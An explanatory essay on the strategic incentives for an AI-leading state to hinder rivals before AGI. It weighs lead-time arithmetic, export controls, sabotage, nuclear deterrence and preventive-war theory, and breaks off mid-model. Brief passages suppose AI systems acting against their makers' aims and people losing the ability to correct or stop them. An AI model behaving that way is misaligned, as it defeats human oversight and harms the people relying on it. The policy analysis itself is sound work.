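# Why a State Leading in AI Might Try to Keep Rivals from Artificial General Intelligence

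## What it means to stop a rival before superintelligence

A state that leads in artificial intelligence may believe that its lead will be decisive at some later stage, and may see a rival close behind. It then has a reason to prevent the rival from reaching that stage, or at least to delay it. Writers on the subject nearly always have the United States in mind as the leader and China as the rival, though the reasoning would hold for any two states.

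Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ in their details. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets a higher standard, the level of the most competent humans, while *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) mostly adds that the system must have some autonomy. Because of these differences, and because a few writers hold that AGI has already arrived, a state that resolves to stop a rival "before AGI" has no agreed threshold to watch for.

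Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and his co-authors suggest that the gap might resemble the one between people and fieldmice. The route from AGI to superintelligence that most worries strategists is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves rapidly because AI systems do the research that improves it. This might not happen, or might happen slowly enough for others to keep up.

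A state that reaches a technology early may have a first-mover advantage, meaning it gains more than it would have by arriving later. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others. Whether superintelligence would confer such a lead is in dispute. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed a chapter to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

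Strategists also distinguish preventive action from preemptive attack, terms that people often confuse. Preventive action is any step, from trade restrictions to war, that a state takes now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, for example, because it feared that Iraq, which had no nuclear weapon at the time, might have one some years later. A preemptive attack is one that a state makes because it believes the other side is about to attack. The textbook case is Israel's strike on Egypt's airfields in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed in Sinai, although historians still argue over how close Egypt was to attacking.

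Nearly everything a leader in AI might do to a follower is preventive in this sense, because catching up is not an attack. The categories are harder to separate in a case raised by Miles Brundage, another contributor to the same volume. He warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. That state would be responding to a future shift in power, but as urgently as if it expected an imminent attack.

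### The interval between AGI and superintelligence

The leader's incentive to hinder a rival depends on whether the rival would reach AGI before the leader reaches superintelligence. Suppose the leader needs T months to get from AGI to superintelligence, and the rival is L months behind. If L is larger than T, the leader has superintelligence before the rival has AGI, and has little reason to hinder it. If L is smaller, the rival has AGI for the last T − L months before the leader reaches superintelligence. With T at six months and L at three, the rival has three months in which it can put its own AI researchers to work, steal, threaten or bargain. The leader can shorten this period by racing, which reduces T, or by hindering the rival, which increases L.

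Nobody knows either number in advance. The leader may also have to choose before it has AGI, because measures such as export controls work slowly. Specialists disagree about whether the danger comes from a long wait. Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI, when states misjudge each other's abilities and intentions, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. If Kreps is right, a leader that delays its rival could prolong the uncertainty that makes war more likely.

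A leading state's reason for hindering a rival depends on its goal. The most ambitious goal is lasting dominance. A leader with this goal wants a decisive strategic advantage, which a rival with its own AGI might undermine. Promises of good intentions from the rival would not help, because the rival's independence is itself the obstacle to dominance.

A more defensive leader wants only to avoid being dominated by a rival with superintelligence. Reliable evidence that neither side would build it could, at least in principle, satisfy such a leader. The follower shares this fear, and probably feels it more strongly because it is falling behind. Karl Mueller, also writing in the RAND volume, stresses that decision-makers act on what they believe about the technology. Even if AGI could not make a disarming first strike possible, a state that feared its rival was about to gain that ability could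 still take preventive action.

The remaining motive is to gain time for safety. A government may worry about loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their aims. It may then want its own companies to go slowly between AGI and superintelligence, which makes T longer, but it may not dare to if the rival would use the slowdown to overtake them. Hindering the rival gives them room to slow down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) reason similarly in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. They want American companies to pace their work even if no deal with China proves possible, so they ask how large the gap would be if the Americans slowed down. A rival that slowed down by agreement would serve the purpose of gaining time as well as one that fell behind under pressure, but it would not serve dominance as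 well.

An export ban may look the same from outside whatever the motive behind it. Officials in one government may well back the same policy for different reasons, and the follower has to guess which of those reasons will prevail.

The available means, in rough order of severity, are these:

- Secrecy keeps the leader's methods and its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, out of the rival's hands.
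- Export controls deny the rival the specialised chips that supply compute, the processing power for training and running AI.
- Sabotage covertly damages the rival's data centres, software or models, and one proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would turn the threat of it into a form of deterrence.
- Armed attack destroys the facilities openly and risks war.

More severe actions tend to be more visible, but not always. A large air strike would be obvious to everyone, while the victim of a cyberattack or assassination might never establish who was responsible. That makes covert action tempting and hard to deter by threatening retaliation.

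### How the idea developed

The statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, but the current strategic argument comes mostly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked whether the first project to reach superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. His answer depended on a comparison much like the one between T and L. He thought the front-runner would probably finish alone if the transition took days or weeks, but that several projects would probably be competing at the same time if it took many years. He was writing about any such project, whether it belonged to a company, one government or a group of states.

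In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of even a year or two in superintelligence could decide a military contest, and that the United States therefore had to stay ahead of China and protect its laboratories' secrets. He also wanted a lead large enough to give the country time for safety work if development became dangerous. The essays treat all three motives together, which is part of their appeal but also makes it hard to say how large a lead would be enough. Rendall and colleagues cite both Bostrom and Aschenbrenner among those who think that reaching superintelligence first might let a state take over the world, and they argue that this prospect could set off an arms race.

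By early 2025 the argument had reached Congress. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation with long ties to the defence establishment, published a paper in February on what AGI would mean for national security. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, then took its case to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee in March. He asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of human ones. The five problems are:

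1. Wonder weapons: AGI might give whoever has it first a sudden and decisive military capability.
2. Systemic shifts in power: AGI might change the balance between states more gradually, through their economies, science and armed forces.
3. Nonexperts with weapons of mass destruction: AGI might give people without training the knowledge to build them.
4. Artificial entities with agency: AI might act on its own account, against the aims of the people who made it.
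5. Instability: the pursuit of AGI might itself lead states into miscalculation and conflict, whether or not anybody obtains it.

Wonder weapons and shifts in power give a leader reason to hinder a rival, but trying to do so may cause instability. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, a summary of one of Mitre's talks, records his warning that progress on one problem can make another worse. A campaign to hold back a rival is an example, because it might lower the risk that the rival gets a wonder weapon first while raising the risk of war.

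### Where AI stands in December 2026

American companies lead, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but the size of their lead depends on the measure. The most recent figure is from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which counts the days open-weight models, which anyone can download, took to match scores that proprietary models had already reached. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) had put the lag between open and closed models at about four months.

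Both figures compare open models with closed ones, so they are only a proxy for the gap between China and the United States. A closed Chinese model could be nearer to the front than Kimi, and American companies have models that they have not released. Other measures vary widely. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026), from a state-owned newspaper, put the difference in performance at around 3 per cent in October, though a few points on a benchmark can take months to make up. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported on a British and American study from July that gave Kimi K3 a score of 32.2 per cent for cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2 for the top American models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since replaced that model and is far better at hacking, so the July result is a poor guide to the gap now. Still, it suggests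 that a rival can be close in general ability and well behind in something with direct military use.

The value of a three-month lead depends on how fast the leading models are improving. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks models' "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. At that rate, a lag of 93 days is about 0.85 of a doubling, so the leader's models can handle tasks roughly 1.8 times as long as the follower's. Mozilla reached a similar ratio, 1.74, from a longer lag and a slower doubling time, and neither ratio looks large enough to amount to dominance.

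METR's estimate of the doubling time seems more reliable than its estimates of the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that every variation tried changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, while one plausible kind of systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A more serious doubt is whether the test tasks resemble real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with data on internal AI use, and found that at an 80 per cent success rate the estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Models' judgment also lags. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows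 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

How much AI already speeds up AI research matters more to the incentive to hinder a rival, because it bears on T. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an 11-week investigation with access to internal data. It found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with some 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The twofold estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. This is the kind of secrecy described above, and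 it leaves outsiders, including Beijing, unsure how fast Anthropic is advancing.

A doubling of overall progress implies that AI has multiplied researchers' labour by much more than two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reasons that progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve more than twice as fast for total progress to double, or three times as fast if each source supplied half of the old pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain requires four to nine times the labour. Because new ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, she estimates that labour must increase perhaps tenfold.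 Her assumptions are simple, and she calls the result very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold.

The AI Futures Project, known for its "AI 2027" scenario, interprets METR's findings as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November was under 4 per cent even in its most aggressive model. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

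Even if AI research is automated early, T may not be short. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, since a shortage of compute for experiments could hold it back. L is also uncertain. tilmanr and Schaeffer note that some of China's capability comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Lifland and colleagues add that if an American company trained an automated researcher in the near future, China could probably steal the recipe and perhaps the weights. Stealing the weights would cut a lead of months to the time needed to copy the files and find enough chips to run them.

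## How a lead in AI could become decisive power

To command a rival, a state leading in AI research has to turn better models into better science, turn that science into wealth and weapons, and then make threats that its rival will yield to. Any of these steps can stall. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a framework for thinking about how the United States or China might gain or lose power as AGI develops. Even the state that reaches AGI first could lose. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, describes how China could let the Americans get there first, steal what it could of their research, and count on being better at putting the technology to use.

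Mueller has also sorted the claims of AGI's advocates into four capabilities that it might give a state:

- Offence: military and cyber power against which other states could not protect themselves.
- Strategic defence: invulnerability to attack, above all to a large nuclear strike.
- Explosive growth: economic expansion that shifts the distribution of power in the state's favour.
- Information control: tools that can manipulate a rival's political system, or even reprogram it.

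All four capabilities are hypothetical, and they would probably not arrive together. Cyber weapons and propaganda are software, so a state could use them almost immediately. A missile shield requires an enormous amount of hardware, and growth takes years to compound. The most dramatic scenario needs only the first capability. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, says superintelligence might yield a weapon able to override cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems. It repeats a comparison with the conquistadors' power over the Aztecs, which overstates the role of technology, since Cortés also benefited from many thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic.

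### From research to growth, weapons and coercion

AI that speeds up AI research would change the balance of power only if it also sped up other research. METR's evidence about Anthropic does not establish how much AI would help design radars or engines. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues observe in *AI and International Security* (2026), a paper from OpenAI, that progress so far has favoured problems with clear right answers, like those in mathematics. A new naval sensor has to be tested at sea before anyone knows whether it works. Still, Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI specialists, more than half of whom saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The respondents presumably know more about AI than about shipbuilding, so the survey shows only that a tenfold speed-up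 is a reasonable guess.

Faster research should bring faster growth. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the annual Economic Report of the President, starts from the usual view that an economy's output depends on labour, capital and total factor productivity, which is how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. If AI could do every human task, a state could add labour by buying more chips and electricity, then reinvest the output in still more of both. The chapter cites the economist Robin Hanson's view that growth would then be explosive, but does not explore it further because its own analysis covers only specialised AI.

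Growth gives the leader power over its rival only if it is fast and the rival cannot match it for a long time. Suppose that two economies are the same size and both grow at 3 per cent a year, until AGI lifts the leader's growth to 30 per cent. If the rival makes the same jump six months later, the leader ends up about 12 per cent larger. If the rival takes five years, the leader ends up 3.2 times larger. RAND has a framework for deciding when economic feedback turns a temporary technological lead into a lasting limit on a rival's ability to compete. It warns against both overreacting to a lead that will pass and underestimating the conditions that would make one last. Gradual gains also alarm the follower less. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) points out that a follower facing such gains would lose more from a war than from falling somewhat behind.

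Pruet and colleagues argue from history that general advances in technology and economic strength have often mattered more than particular weapons. The marine chronometer was a commercial instrument that let ships find their longitude, but it also allowed European navies to reach countries that had been safe from them. This kind of advantage may be very large, but it takes time to build.

A state needs factories and soldiers to turn AGI's ideas into military power. James Fearon, whose chapter in the RAND volume is the fullest case against a decisive advantage, imagines that AGI has devised a brilliant plan for drone swarms. People must still set up the production lines, and an army must then fit the swarms into its operations, which takes thousands more decisions. The people making those decisions have different goals and withhold some information. AGI could not remove all of these obstacles,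 because some are mathematical. Under Arrow's theorem, for example, no method of combining individual preferences into a collective choice can meet every condition on a short list of modest ones. Fearon suspects that the biggest military gains may go to whichever state uses AGI to make its defence industry radically more efficient, which probably depends more on government and society than on AGI.

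Many of the security experts Pruet and colleagues interviewed also thought adoption would be decisive. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared armed forces that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

How far such weapons allow coercion depends on the opponent. Fearon accepts that early users of AGI could take territory from a state without nuclear weapons, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. They might also take marginal territory from a nuclear power that cared less about it than they did. Better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But he guesses that AGI would favour the defence once both sides had it, because attackers have to cross ground exposed to improved surveillance and firepower. Gains like these would matter a great deal to Taiwan, but they fall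 far short of a decisive strategic advantage.

Controlling information could give the leader decisive power without relying on factories or armies. Fearon thinks it fanciful that AGI could quickly persuade huge majorities of whatever its owner wanted, though he admits that little could stop an AGI that did. Judging by social media, he expects propaganda made with AGI to leave people more divided and less willing to trust anyone, which would weaken the follower without giving the leader control of it.

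### The arithmetic of lead time

Whether the leader can complete these steps before its rival catches up depends partly on the length of its lead and how much AGI speeds up its research. If the leader reaches AGI six months before its rival, and its research runs at ten times the old pace during those months, it will be ahead by what used to be five years of progress when the rival reaches AGI. In general, the lead measured at the old pace is the calendar lead multiplied by the speed-up.

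Pruet and colleagues make a similar calculation for undersea sensing, the technology for finding submarines. If AI made it advance ten times faster from 2030, it would make a century of progress by 2040. At that point, the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have made its first deployment, but undersea sensing would already be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

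The result changes a good deal with the inputs:

| Lead on the calendar | Speed-up of research | Lead at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10 times | 5 years |
| 6 months | 3 times | 18 months |
| 6 months | 2 times | 1 year |
| 93 days | 10 times | about 2.5 years |
| 93 days | 2 times | about 6 months |

The last row combines the current lag of the best open-weight model with METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up. Neither figure measures military research, but together they suggest that today's lead, at today's pace, amounts to roughly half a year of ordinary progress, which few people would call decisive.

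A tenfold speed-up requires more than very good AI. The policy researcher Govind Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, points out that even infinitely capable AI would stop accelerating a project once it had to wait for experiments. He calls this an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a share f of the work goes s times faster and the rest goes at the old speed, the whole project goes 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times faster. If AI speeds up half of the work tenfold, the project goes only 1.8 times faster, and six months of work achieves what would have taken 11 months, instead of five years. If AI did that half instantly, the project would still go only twice as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, the experiments, tests and approvals that remain at human speed must have taken less than a tenth of the original time.

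Manufacturing time limits the lead in a different way. If the leader has the design for a new weapon three months after it reaches AGI and needs two years to build the weapon in quantity, the weapon enters service in month 27. A rival following the same path six months behind has its own version in month 33, so the leader has the weapon to itself for six months, however many years of science went into the design. If the rival could build it in 18 months, both would field it at the same time. This is a real possibility with China, whose industrial capacity Pimpale rates above America's.

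Slow adoption has the same effect. If the leader's forces needed a year longer than the rival's to reorganise around the weapon, a six-month lead would become a six-month lag. Mueller assumes that major economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to integrate AGI widely. Theft could shorten the lead before any of this began. A rival that copied the leader's models two months after the leader reached AGI would be two months behind from then on.

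The leader gains a much larger advantage if research keeps accelerating. At a hundred times the old pace, it would make fifty years of progress in six months. Some of that progress might ease the bottlenecks themselves, through factories that are quicker to build or tests that need fewer trials. But if the rival's research speeds up by the same factor when it reaches AGI, the gap stops widening, and at ten times the old pace the rival can cover the leader's five-year advantage in six months. As Davidson noted, the evidence for continued acceleration is only moderate, so the most important number in this calculation, the pace of research, remains uncertain.

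### Advantages that arrive as software

Software avoids most of these delays, so a sudden advantage is most likely there, and there have been two examples in 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its ability to hack. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but could not establish how much the model helped to find flaws in practice.

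Seven months is a large jump for a single release, though a rival whose models improved at the trend rate would match it seven months later. Anthropic's restriction lasted only about two months. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The organisations in Project Glasswing had meanwhile used their early access for defence, and once they had repaired a flaw, no government could use it against them. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, takes Mythos as a sign that AI could also be used offensively, to confuse or delay a rival's early-warning systems, although he thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack them outright.

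The other example concerns cryptography, the mathematics that protects secret communications. OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about weaknesses they had found, and in early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their research. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

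A state that alone could read its rivals' messages would have a great advantage, as Britain and the United States did for much of the Second World War. It would not need to build anything, and it could keep the advantage for as long as nobody noticed. It is not publicly known whether these weaknesses would allow this. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), warned against assuming that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Any sufficiently good model could find the same mathematical weakness, so such a lead could end without a theft or a leak.

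In both cases, private companies held the advantage first and decided who else would share it. A government that relies on its national lead therefore also relies on its companies. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control AGI developed by an American laboratory.

### Why Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive

Even a very large technological lead may not be worth much against a rival with nuclear weapons. Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, Fearon holds that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because a state could use them to destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army, more than because of the size of the explosions. Even a state that would lose any conventional war is therefore protected if it has a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and answer with a devastating one.

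Fearon's example is North Korea. Its population is 7 per cent of America's and 2 per cent of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with either of theirs. Before nuclear weapons existed, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power, unless another great power was its ally. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea, but it can neither safely invade the country nor make the Kim regime give up its weapons programme. Fearon compares the great-power wars of the past to wrestling matches, in which size and strength matter, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. Explosive growth would make the leading state stronger, but it would not make that state care more about who rules China than China's current rulers do.

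A state could escape this only if AGI gave it either a disarming first strike, which destroys a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them, or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks both are unlikely, partly for reasons that would apply to any intelligence, however great. One is randomisation. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose between lines of attack, AGI cannot predict the choice, at least until the order goes out, because it lacks the information that determines how the coin falls. Missiles that change course unpredictably would exploit the same limit.

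Complexity is a greater obstacle, because nobody can test the whole operation in advance. The attacker has to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at nearly the same moment. If the plan had a thousand independent steps, each 99.9 per cent reliable, the chance that every step would succeed would be only 37 per cent. Backups would improve the odds, but the attacker would not know how reliable each step was. This uncertainty is central to Fearon's argument, because he cannot see how AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success when thousands of uncertain steps depend on one another and no realistic trial is possible. Simulations would help only to the extent that their assumptions were right.

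Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, goes further in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). An attacker looking for hidden weapons must combine data from many sensors into one picture, a task known as sensor fusion. According to Fearon, Geist uses theoretical computer science to argue that this problem is intractable in a disarming strike, meaning that no physically possible computer could solve it. The defender can also make the problem harder at will by adding decoys. But results about intractability often concern exact solutions or the hardest cases, and an attacker might manage with a good approximation in the case it faced. Intractability alone may therefore not be enough to protect the weapons, and the defender would also have to maintain its deceptions.

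A perfect missile shield would still leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon notes that a state might smuggle in small nuclear devices, much as traffickers smuggle huge volumes of drugs, or use uncrewed underwater vehicles against ports. Worries about American missile defence appear to have already contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that steers itself over long distances. Fearon also passes on a colleague's suggestion that submarines could move to large lakes, such as Superior and Baikal, if AGI made them easy to detect in the oceans. A cyberattack on a rival's command systems would probably have only a temporary effect, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

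Fearon concedes that highly effective mind control would defeat his argument if one side had it first. He also accepts that AGI might weaken second-strike forces as currently deployed. He thinks the threatened state could restore its deterrent, but only through an arms race that would be costly and might be dangerous. His claim that AGI will not end mutual vulnerability therefore allows for an unpleasant period while states adjust.

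### The case that a lead could undo deterrence

Some analysts worry that AI could locate submarines and mobile launchers, or make a leak-proof missile defence possible. Pimpale makes a detailed case for this that does not depend on superintelligence. He agrees that an attacker would have to meet several very demanding requirements at once, but he thinks expense, rather than physics, has protected nuclear forces so far. His main concept is the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of an extra weapon with the price of neutralising it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, missile defence is a bad investment. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, missile defence would become a sensible investment. The satellites and underwater drones needed to follow submarines would become cheaper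 too.

Pimpale predicts that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and produce. But his example, in which the cost of an interceptor falls from $10 million to $100,000, requires a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would only make an interceptor as expensive as a missile. A much richer state might be willing to spend that much, but it would have no cost advantage.

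Even a tenfold reduction looks hard to achieve on his figures, which come from the launch companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development accounts for 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and sales and administration for 21 to 22 per cent. If AI made all of this free, total costs would fall by a factor of between two and a little over three. To reach a tenfold reduction, the rest of the spending, which includes materials, welding and assembly, would also have to fall to between a third and a fifth of its present level. Some of it might fall. For example, a star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand, because the maker has to recover research and testing costs from a small number of sales. Such costs would shrink if AI did the research, but also if a government simply ordered thousands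 of star trackers.

Pimpale's answer to the problem of complexity is the planned shield, because a first strike can miss some weapons if interceptors can stop them. His longer essay envisions about 100,000 interceptors in space, whereas the United States now has 44 interceptors in all, each with an accuracy of 55 per cent. But the shield would also be an immensely complex system that had to work the first time it was used in a real attack, so Fearon's objection about testing would apply to it too. Nor would it stop a bomb that arrived in a shipping container.

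Pimpale's argument has some historical support. Pimpale writes that the United States could detect and track almost all of the Soviet Union's missile submarines in the 1980s. A secret government study in 1983 indicated that, under generous assumptions, a new type of American missile might have destroyed all 1,398 Soviet silos. Second-strike forces have evidently been less secure at some times than at others. However, the United States did not attack, which fits Fearon's guess that few leaders would think a first strike worth the risk even if it became more likely to succeed.

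Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to acquire a disarming capability. He puts the current American lead at about seven months. If that lead held, a rival on the same path could begin its own programme when the leader was between a tenth and a third of the way through. Pimpale replies that the state with better AI could respond to each countermeasure faster than its rival could think of new ones. But he also says that the ability to retaliate tends to be much easier to maintain than a defence against it.

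The leader might hope to win without attacking. Pimpale suggests that if the leader built its new systems openly, the rival might capitulate once it saw that it could not survive a nuclear war. Building them openly would also give the rival time to prepare countermeasures. A secret programme would avoid this problem, but espionage could expose it, and the leader would gain nothing from it without carrying out an attack.

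Rendall and colleagues question Fearon's reasoning more generally. Fearon asks how anyone can constructively define superintelligence if people cannot currently conceive of it, and he prefers to begin with what it could not do. They answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. They make this point while discussing loss of control of AI, so it addresses his doubts about superintelligence in general. They are more agnostic about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent, and remark that people who speculate about this may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

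Their reply is a good reason not to put the probability at zero, but a government can't use it to work out what the probability is. Fearon also objects that there is no meaningful way to discuss policy if AGI may have any power that the laws of physics allow. He adds that racing to get it first would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such powers. Some of the limits he describes also seem to hold for any mind, including the one that the coin toss illustrates. The comparison with gorillas is a stronger objection to his belief that defenders will always have a countermeasure, because they might face a method of attack that no human has thought of.

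Fearon and Pimpale disagree mainly about whether a state without the best AI would have the money and time to protect its deterrent. Fearon thinks such a state would have many options, most of which involve hiding, moving or multiplying its weapons. Pimpale fears that each new silo could cost more to build than the leading state would spend to neutralise it. They also make different assumptions about how much risk an attacker would accept. Fearon asks whether AGI could give the leading state high confidence of success, while Pimpale considers governments that might tolerate losing a city or two, particularly if already at war.

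Fearon's premises seem more likely to hold if the lead is only a few months, because the follower could respond during most of the time the leader spends building. Pimpale's argument becomes much stronger if the lead widens to several years, which could happen if AI research kept accelerating after the leader reached AGI while the follower still had not.

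## Why a leader may act before its rival catches up

A leader that expects its advantage to fade could use the remaining time to bargain. It might agree to leave its rival alone in return for the rival's promise not to threaten anyone once it had its own AGI. The theory of preventive war explains why the leader might reject even a generous offer of this kind. It also identifies many circumstances in which the leader would do better to accept.

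In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), the political scientist Jack Levy distinguished the preventive motive from preventive war. The motive arises when political leaders think their state's military strength is falling behind that of a rising adversary and fear what will follow. A government with a strong preventive motive may still choose an embargo or do nothing. In *Preventive War* (2011), Levy reserves the term "preventive war" for preventive action that uses military force.

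### Why the leader may not trust a promise

James Fearon, who doubts that AGI would undo nuclear deterrence, worked out much of this theory three decades earlier. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when war is costly and two states that know roughly how a war would end could agree on a similar outcome without fighting. He imagines two people dividing $100, each of whom can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of taking it all. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them, so any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both. To explain a war, one must therefore show both that a state expects to gain from it and why that state cannot get something better by agreement.

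Fearon finds two convincing explanations for why rational states go to war. First, states hide their strength or resolve to get better terms, and so misjudge each other. Second, a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use that strength later, so a bargain that would suit both sides fails. He argues that this second problem, called a commitment problem, causes preventive war.

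In a dispute over Taiwan, the United States, ahead in AI, could agree not to interfere with China's AI progress if China accepts the present arrangements around the island. Once China got AGI, its chances in a war would improve, and it would ask for new terms. The United States would give way, because it would now face a worse war than if it had fought earlier. Both governments can foresee this when they make the deal. Even if China were sincere, the problem would remain, because its government would face the same temptation later and might have different members by then.

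A leader may act before its rival catches up even if neither state is especially aggressive or misunderstands the other. According to Fearon, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, rather than because it expects an invasion. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but controlling so much oil would have given it great leverage. A leader in AI could likewise be sure that its rival won't attack and still worry about losing allies or markets.

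Even if only one state can have a decisive strategic advantage from superintelligence, leaving nothing to share, the obstacle to a peaceful agreement is still a commitment problem. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains that two sides who cannot divide a prize could draw lots for it, with the odds set to match each side's chance of winning a war. Each would have the same chance of getting the prize as in a war, without the destruction, but the loser would have no reason to respect the result.

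Fearon mentions two ways out. The rising state could give up some of its new strength, much as European powers that gained territory sometimes let their neighbours gain some too. In AI, this might mean accepting a limit on compute. Or the declining state could commit to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms, which would leave the rising state with no extra leverage. That seems less promising here, since few people would believe a threat to fight a rival that has nuclear weapons and AGI over terms the threatening state could tolerate.

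The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. But Fearon thinks that in 1914, fear of Russia's growing army made German leaders much more willing to risk war, but probably wasn't enough to cause one by itself. Similarly, a state leading in AI might never plan a war over AI, but it might take greater risks in a crisis over something else because it expected to be weaker in the next one.

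### When war beats the best available deal

A simple model shows how large the shift in power must be before no deal can prevent war. Two states dispute a good, such as influence over a region, that is worth 1 in each period. If they fight, the winner keeps the good for ever. The leader would win with probability p today, but only with probability q from the next period on, when the rival has caught up. Both states value anything they get next period at δ times what it would be worth today, so keeping the good for ever is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). War causes a one-off loss of c to the leader and k to the rival.

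If the leader attacks today, it can expect p/(1 − δ) − c.

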